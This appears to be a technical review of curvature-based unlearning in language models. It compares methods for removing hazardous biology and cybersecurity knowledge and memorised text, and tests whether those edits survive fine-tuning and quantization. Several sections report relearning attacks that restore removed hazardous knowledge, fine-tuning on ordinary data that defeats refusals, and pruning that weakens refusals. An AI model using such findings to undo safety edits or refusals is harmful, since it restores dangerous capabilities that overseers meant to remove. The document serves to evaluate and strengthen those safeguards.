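McKinney and colleagues' most direct test of curvature used Phi-1.5, a small language model fine-tuned on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. The task was to forget 10% of these authors. The researchers took a single step and changed only the matrix in the denominator, using the identity, the diagonal, K-FAC, or EKFAC, which corrects K-FAC's eigenvalues. For each matrix, they varied the step size and compared forget quality with the KL divergence on the retain set.

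K-FAC and EKFAC performed similarly, and both did much better than the diagonal. The diagonal eventually reached high forget quality, but only with large losses in specificity and general usefulness. Computing the full EKFAC estimate took about as long as retraining on the fine-tuning data. K-FAC, or EKFAC with fewer samples, was faster and nearly as good.

This is evidence about using curvature in an update, and it doesn't show that a diagonal score ranks weights badly for deletion. An update divides by the curvature, so entries that are too small distort it much more than they distort a saliency score. McKinney and colleagues added a constant of $10^{-10}$ to the diagonal's entries, which does little to limit the effect of very small ones, and they used a larger constant for K-FAC. The diagonal might have done better with more damping.

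Interactions between weights also matter in an update, because every weight moves at once. If they were negligible in Phi-1.5, K-FAC and a well-damped diagonal should have given similar results. The gap between their results is some evidence that interactions are large in a language model, which is a reason to distrust diagonal scores summed over large sets of located weights.

Forget quality in TOFU is the p-value from a statistical test that compares the edited model with a model retrained without the forgotten authors. The test checks whether both models favour correct answers over similar wrong ones to the same degree, and a value near 1 means it found no difference. On Llama-2-7B, with 10% of the authors marked for forgetting, K-FADE scored 0.85 and SOUL scored about $6 \times 10^{-14}$, while their general usefulness was nearly equal (0.57 and 0.58).

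When asked about an author it was meant to forget, the SOUL model produced strings of Cyrillic and other unusual characters, whereas a retrained model would invent a plausible answer. SOUL's score therefore doesn't mean that the model still had its knowledge of the authors. McKinney and colleagues ran SOUL with its default settings, and explain that their measure of forget quality is stricter than the one Jia and colleagues used. The K-FADE model's answers about forgotten authors also sometimes broke down, into fragments of names.

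### Hazardous knowledge with richer curvature

McKinney and colleagues then used K-FADE to try to remove Zephyr-7B's ability to answer the WMDP questions. They took four steps on biology papers and four on cybersecurity text, using EKFAC and editing only layers 3 to 6. They compared the result with RMU, which disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text, and ELM, which steers the model towards harmless answers. The last column is the average KL divergence per token from the original model on 30,000 ordinary instructions.

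| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Fluency (out of 10) | Change in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 44.7 | 58.4 | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8 | 27.3 | 56.7 | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 57.5 | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1 | 27.7 | 57.2 | 6.91 | 0.029 |

All three methods brought accuracy on the hazardous questions close to guessing, and their MMLU scores are within a point of one another. K-FADE's advantage is specificity, since it changed the model's ordinary outputs 45% less than RMU did. It also did far better than dampening on the same model, but those two edits differ in almost everything, including objective, number of steps and layers, so the gap can't be attributed to K-FAC alone. McKinney and colleagues did try SOUL on this task in preliminary runs and found that it lowered MMLU accuracy more for the same reduction in biology accuracy.

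Some severe local damage does not show up in the average change in outputs. K-FADE and RMU made the model produce gibberish on a small share of the instructions, mostly ones that mentioned viruses, hacking or computer security. K-FADE's worst cases were mostly about cell biology, virology and genetics, which are also ordinary school and university subjects. ELM changed almost every answer slightly and damaged the model's ability to write simple programs.

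Later methods use the same kind of curvature to constrain edits. *CrispEdit* (2026) and *CurvDelta* (2026) allow changes only along directions with low K-FAC curvature, where a small change should barely affect the outputs meant to be preserved. For a matrix with $d_{in}$ inputs and $d_{out}$ outputs, *CrispEdit* needs memory proportional to $d_{in}^2 + d_{out}^2$ instead of $d_{in}^2 d_{out}^2$. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) uses K-FAC to propose an edit and measures curvature on a fixed set of examples outside the target.

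### What depends on flat directions

A direction with low curvature on general text can still be useful. Merullo and colleagues tested this in a few feed-forward matrices of OLMo-2-7B. They ranked each matrix's components by K-FAC curvature, kept the most curved ones that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. Their ranking uses the curvature $\lambda_i \mu_j$ alone, whereas a saliency score would multiply it by the squared size of the component, $C_{ij}^2$.

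They expected this edit to suppress memorised text. Each memorised passage is sharply sensitive to its own set of directions in weight space. One such direction might have a curvature of 100 on one example in 10,000 and zero on the others, which averages to 0.01. A direction with a curvature of 1 on every example averages 1, so it ranks far higher, even though the first direction matters 100 times more on the memorised passage.

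Merullo and colleagues measured recitation by giving the model the first 64 tokens of memorised training passages and checking whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. They also tested famous quotations. One alternative edit used singular values, which depend only on the weights. Another, Balanced Subnet, used examples of memorised and ordinary text to learn which individual weights to mask.

| Edit | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on ordinary text |
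|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

Editing by singular values worked about as well as editing by curvature, which weakens the case that K-FAC was necessary. The comparison isn't exact, since each method edited the layers that suited it best. In the one-billion-weight OLMo-2, curvature had a clearer lead on quotations. The model recited 27.7% of them after the curvature edit, compared with 39.6% after the singular-value edit.

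The K-FAC edit also harmed some abilities much more than others. For each kind of test, the table gives the range of accuracy the edited model kept, relative to the original model.

| Ability | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |

In one problem about counting sheep, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning step by step, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic may depend on memorised sums or on precise calculations that use narrow directions, but their experiment can't show which.

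Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% relative to the original on the chief executives of companies, but changed by only a few points on relations such as a country's largest city. The ordering by frequency is approximate because the researchers took it from an earlier OLMo model and a measure related to frequency.

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) checked the explanation with exact Fisher matrices for each layer, so errors in K-FAC can't account for their result. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and added 500 images of random noise with random labels, which the network could only memorise. Keeping about 45 of the most curved directions in the first layer preserved nearly all the accuracy on real images, but the network recognised fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last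 layer, the same procedure didn't separate the two kinds of image at all.

Bernstein and colleagues also trained a network with 10% of the labels wrong. In one of the later layers, Fisher values from correctly labelled images separated real learning from memorised errors well, while values from the full training set did so less clearly. So whether a flat direction holds memorised material depends on the layer and on the data used to average the Fisher values. The procedure removes rarely used material in general, and they stress that it can't pick out particular items to forget.

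### Rare capabilities in an average

Hazardous knowledge and refusals are both rare in general text, so a saliency score averaged over such text can rank the weights behind either as unimportant. An engineer who compresses a model with that score may weaken its refusals without noticing. Li, Yi and colleagues pruned an image-and-text model with scores from ordinary data, and its refusals weakened.

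The main danger in removing hazardous knowledge is damaging other rare abilities. Suppose a weight has a Fisher value of 1 on hazardous biology, 5 on vaccine research, and 0 on everything else in the retain set. If vaccine research makes up 0.1% of the retain set, the weight's average Fisher value across that set is 0.005. Its value on hazardous biology is 200 times that average, so dampening with $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$ shrinks the weight to 0.5% of its size, even though it matters five times as much for vaccine research as for hazardous biology.

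Richer curvature doesn't correct this, because K-FAC averages over the same data. A Gauss-Newton step divides the forget gradient by the average curvature, so for a gradient of a given size it moves furthest along flat directions. *CrispEdit* and *CurvDelta* confine their edits to such directions, but Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that arithmetic and rare facts depend on them. A guarantee about average loss does little to protect these abilities, since a rise of 1.0 in the loss on 0.1% of the text raises the average by only 0.001.

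A researcher can reduce the risk by computing Fisher values separately for each field worth keeping and using the largest instead of the average. In the example, the ratio for vaccine research alone is 0.2, so dampening would leave the weight unchanged. McKinney and colleagues took a step in this direction for cybersecurity by making half of their retain set harmless cybersecurity text. For biology they used only Wikipedia articles, and K-FADE's largest side effects were in biology. They attribute the side effects to the virology papers in the forget set. Repeating the experiment with harmless biology text in the retain set would show whether the choice of retain data contributed.

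## Testing whether an edit survives further training and quantization

Removing hazardous knowledge from a model is of limited use if the knowledge comes back after release. Anyone with a copy of the weights can train the model further, and many users round the weights to save memory. A saliency score can't predict whether an edit will survive these changes, because it estimates the loss only near the current weights. Further training changes those weights and can restore a behaviour through weights that the edit didn't alter.

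### How training repairs a deletion

Further training can repair the damage from a deletion by adjusting the remaining weights. In the earlier three-weight network, adjusting weight 2 after deleting weight 1 repaired 90% of the damage.

The Optimal Brain Surgeon score comes closest to measuring durability, because it estimates the damage that remains after the other weights have adjusted. But it assumes that the deleted weight stays at zero. Pruning keeps it there, but someone fine-tuning a released model has no reason to. In the same network, weight 3 is 0.9, and the loss has a curvature of 1 along it. Setting the weight to zero gives the loss a slope of −0.9, so ordinary training moves the weight back towards 0.9 and eventually removes all the damage.

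On a quadratic loss, the gradient pulls a deleted weight back with magnitude $H_{ii}|w_i|$ if no other weight has changed. Among weights of equal size, training on the same kind of data therefore pulls hardest on those with the highest diagonal scores. A high score can be a sign that a deletion will be easy to reverse.

### Three results on further training

Laurent and colleagues retrained their pruned image classifiers for as long as they had originally trained them. The Spearman correlation between the change in loss immediately after pruning and the final increase in validation error was 0.67 for the small MNIST network, 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for PreActResNet18. In the two larger networks, one epoch of retraining erased the difference in training loss between magnitude pruning and the score that combines gradient and curvature.

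The correlations are low partly because the networks recovered so completely. In PreActResNet18, each score's best result was within 0.2 percentage points of the unpruned network's error, which left little difference to predict. The choice of weights still mattered in extreme cases. After random pruning, the MNIST network had an error rate of 47%, and the two larger networks could not learn again at all. But those experiments removed over 95% of the weights. A safety edit usually changes far fewer, so further training has many more intact weights to build on.

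Wei and colleagues tested a ranking as a defense by freezing the weights that score highest on refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary instructions and measured attack success on 100 plain harmful requests.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
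| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

In fine-tuning on 100 examples, freezing two-thirds of the model prevented only five of 94 successful attacks. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. Freezing a weight also doesn't preserve its inputs, which change when earlier layers change.

Freezing helped more with 10 examples, but the experiment has no control with randomly chosen frozen weights. Freezing any two-thirds of a model's weights might slow the loss of refusals. Qi and colleagues reported much better protection, but they used both a different score and a different procedure, so it's unclear which one explains the improvement.

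The third result concerns K-FADE, which uses K-FAC curvature to suppress hazardous knowledge. McKinney and colleagues trained the edited Zephyr-7B for 200 steps of eight sequences each, and it regained nearly all its accuracy on the hazardous biology questions. They used three kinds of training text: Wikipedia articles, harmless biology papers, and a small part of the forget set. Even the Wikipedia articles restored the original accuracy of models edited with RMU and ELM. K-FADE resisted the Wikipedia training best but did not withstand training on related documents.

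Recovery after training on Wikipedia is especially strong evidence that most of the knowledge remained in the weights, because general articles are unlikely to teach a model the answers to specialised questions about hazardous biology. K-FADE's better result on this text may overstate its resistance to further training, since its retain set included Wikipedia articles. The edit was designed to leave predictions on them unchanged, so training on them had little to correct.

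McKinney and colleagues could restore part of the suppression without repeating the edit. They stored the difference between the edited and original weights and added it to the fine-tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{edited}} - \theta_{\text{original}})$$

Adding the stored difference after fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the biology questions again, even in models trained on the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE than with RMU or ELM. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could do this after each job with very little computation. It doesn't help once the weights are public, because an attacker can skip this step.

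### Located weights against random ones

Even if further training can reverse an edit, a better choice of weights might slow the reversal. Testing this requires a comparison with randomly chosen weights. Laurent and colleagues made this comparison only for networks that had lost over 95% of their weights, and the freezing and K-FADE experiments did not include one.

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison on ResNet-18 image classifiers. The researchers made each model forget one class of CIFAR-10 images by training it to give those images random wrong labels. They updated either the half of the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set, the half with the highest diagonal Fisher values, a random half, or all of them. Every version stopped recognising the class. The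 researchers then took five images of that class and checked whether the model's internal representation still grouped other images of the class with them.

| Weights allowed to change | Forgotten images recovered |
|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 93.2% |
| Highest diagonal Fisher values | 93.4% |
| Random half | 93.9% |
| All | 93.6% |
| None (model retrained without the class) | 41.5% |

The choice of weights made no difference, and the scores weren't specific enough for it to matter. Sets located for different classes had an average IoU of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for random halves. About 92% of the squared gradient was in the later layers before any selection, so every version changed much the same part of the network. The result may not extend to very small sets, since these contained half of the network. It also comes from probing the representation, not from retraining the whole model.

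Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores its knowledge, so *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) used models in which the location was known. The researchers trained OLMo models with one billion and seven billion weights on personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. The researchers then used existing unlearning methods to remove three of the groups and checked which weights the methods changed.

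Precision here is the probability that a weight from the true location shows more sign of the edit than one from elsewhere, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. A simple gradient method given the true location scored 0.915.

Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models on other people's details and asked again about the people whose details the edits had targeted. The model edited only at the true location leaked the fewest email addresses. SimNPO resisted equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences, despite its poor precision. The attack was mild because it trained only small adapters in the last two layers, where the researchers had planted nothing. Training every layer might have recovered more of the targeted details.

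Other evidence is mixed on whether it matters which weights an edit changes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions removed knowledge just as well as changing located ones. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the choice of weights predicts resistance to relearning more reliably than how far the edit moves the model. Both results could hold if a precise location helps but existing scores rarely find one. Real knowledge may also be less sharply localized than the knowledge in the planted models.

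*Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that an edit ending in a wide, flat region of the forgetting objective should survive small later changes, and uses this to justify selecting weights by sharpness. This argument requires flatness at the edited weights, but the selection uses curvature at the original weights, and a large edit can change the curvature.

### How rounding affects an edit

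Quantization stores each weight at lower precision. A 4-bit format rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels, which are scaled to fit each group of weights. The common NF4 format places its levels closest together around zero, where most weights lie.

Quantization can mostly erase an edit made of tiny changes. Sadhu and colleagues report that the narrowest spacing between levels in the relevant layers of Llama-3.1-8B is about 0.00084. Ordinary gradient ascent changed a typical weight by 0.0000012, which is about 700 times less, so most weights round to the same level as before the edit. Sadhu and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) that found recovery of up to 83% after 4-bit quantization.

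However, rounding doesn't necessarily erase small changes. If weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, about one in 700 crosses to a new level and moves 700 times further than it did in the edit, so the average movement stays the same. In a model with eight billion weights, more than 11 million would cross, so an edit whose effect adds up over many weights could survive with some added noise. Deletions are even more likely to survive, because NF4 has a level at exactly zero, so a weight set to zero stays there.

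Sadhu and colleagues designed their method, MANSU, to survive rounding. It has three steps:

1. Use a gradient-based attribution method to find the feed-forward layers that contribute most to the hazardous answers.
2. Train only those layers to forget, without changing the weights that have the highest diagonal Fisher values on the retain set.
3. Enlarge any change smaller than the spacing between levels until it is big enough to cross a boundary.

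The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions before and after 4-bit quantization, and its accuracy on MMLU before quantization. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO.

| Edit | Biology before | Biology after | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | Not tested | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| Gradient ascent, three layers | 54.7% | 57.3% | 48.3% |
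| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| SimNPO | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |
| MANSU, random layers | 50.0% | 47.6% | 47.0% |

Recovery after quantization was modest. Accuracy rose by at most five points, although the paper's text reports six to seven. When the target was chemistry, the model edited by gradient ascent on all the weights lost two points. MANSU's accuracy fell by four points, which Sadhu and colleagues interpret as quantization strengthening the edit. But 4-bit rounding can lower any model's accuracy, and they didn't quantize the original model for comparison, so the drop could be ordinary quantization damage.

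The version with random layers also survived quantization, so the located layers weren't necessary for durability. They did seem to increase forgetting and raise the MMLU score by ten points, but that comparison used only one random selection of layers.

A curvature argument in the same paper links durability to the size of the located set. Suppose an edit changes $n$ weights by the same amount $\Delta$, and their average Fisher value on the retain set is $\bar F$. Ignoring interactions, the retain loss rises by

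$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, n \bar F \Delta^2$$

If the permitted rise is 0.02 and the average Fisher value is 1, only about 57,000 weights can change by the full spacing between quantization levels. This is close to the size of the sets Orgad and colleagues deleted, and it suggests that a small, concentrated edit can survive rounding more easily than a diffuse one.

But the formula fails badly on MANSU itself. The edit changes about 3.2% of the weights, or 257 million. If each changes by at least the spacing, the formula predicts that the retain loss will rise by about 90. An increase that large would make the model useless, yet its MMLU score fell by only three points. The assumed Fisher value is probably far too high for these weights, which would make the limit of 57,000 too strict.

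The third step is also puzzling. The listed settings allow at most 30 training steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, so training could move a typical weight by only about 0.00003. Enlarging such changes to 0.00084 multiplies them by about 28 and keeps little more than their signs. This should harm general ability, but the MMLU score was higher with the enlargement (57.3%) than without it (47.1%). Other researchers should replicate the result before relying on it.

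### What an evaluator should ask for

An evaluator should briefly retrain the edited model on both ordinary text from outside the retain set and harmless text from the same field as the forget set. A few hundred steps may be enough, as K-FADE's recovery shows. Training on the hazardous material itself is a harsher test but harder to interpret, because it can introduce facts the model never learned. If the evaluator includes it, the test questions should cover facts that are not in the training text.

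Slow recovery of the removed knowledge counts in an edit's favour only if the model has kept its general abilities. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a relearning attack on edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B restored 27 points of accuracy on hazardous questions after RMU and 30 after a variant of it. Some other versions recovered little, but only because the edit had already destroyed their general abilities. The evaluator should therefore measure general ability before and after retraining.

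It is useful to compare how slowly an edited model relearns with how slowly a model that never held the knowledge in its weights learns it. Retraining a large language model from scratch usually takes too much compute, but *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) approximates this with less compute by training a new, randomly initialised model to imitate the edited one. The new model kept the edited behaviour and relearned the removed ability substantially more slowly than the edited model did, which suggests that traces in the old weights had made relearning fast.

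Measurements taken before an attack can help choose which models to test, but they can't replace retraining. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) found that one such measurement predicted how much an edited model would recover, but not which facts would return. For hazardous knowledge, a few specific facts could matter more than the average.

To test quantization, the evaluator should round both the original and the edited model to the format that users will run, then compare their accuracy on hazardous and ordinary questions. Quantizing the edited model after retraining is also worthwhile, since users may do both.

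Each of these tests needs a control edit on random weights, matched to the located set in number, layer and size. Both edits should use the same objective, and the evaluator should adjust their strength until they suppress the target equally well before retraining starts. Otherwise, retraining has less to restore after the weaker edit. Several random sets are better than one, because a single set can be unusually good or bad. If the target recovers as fast after the located edit as after the random ones, choosing weights by saliency has not made the edit more durable, even if it has reduced the side effects.
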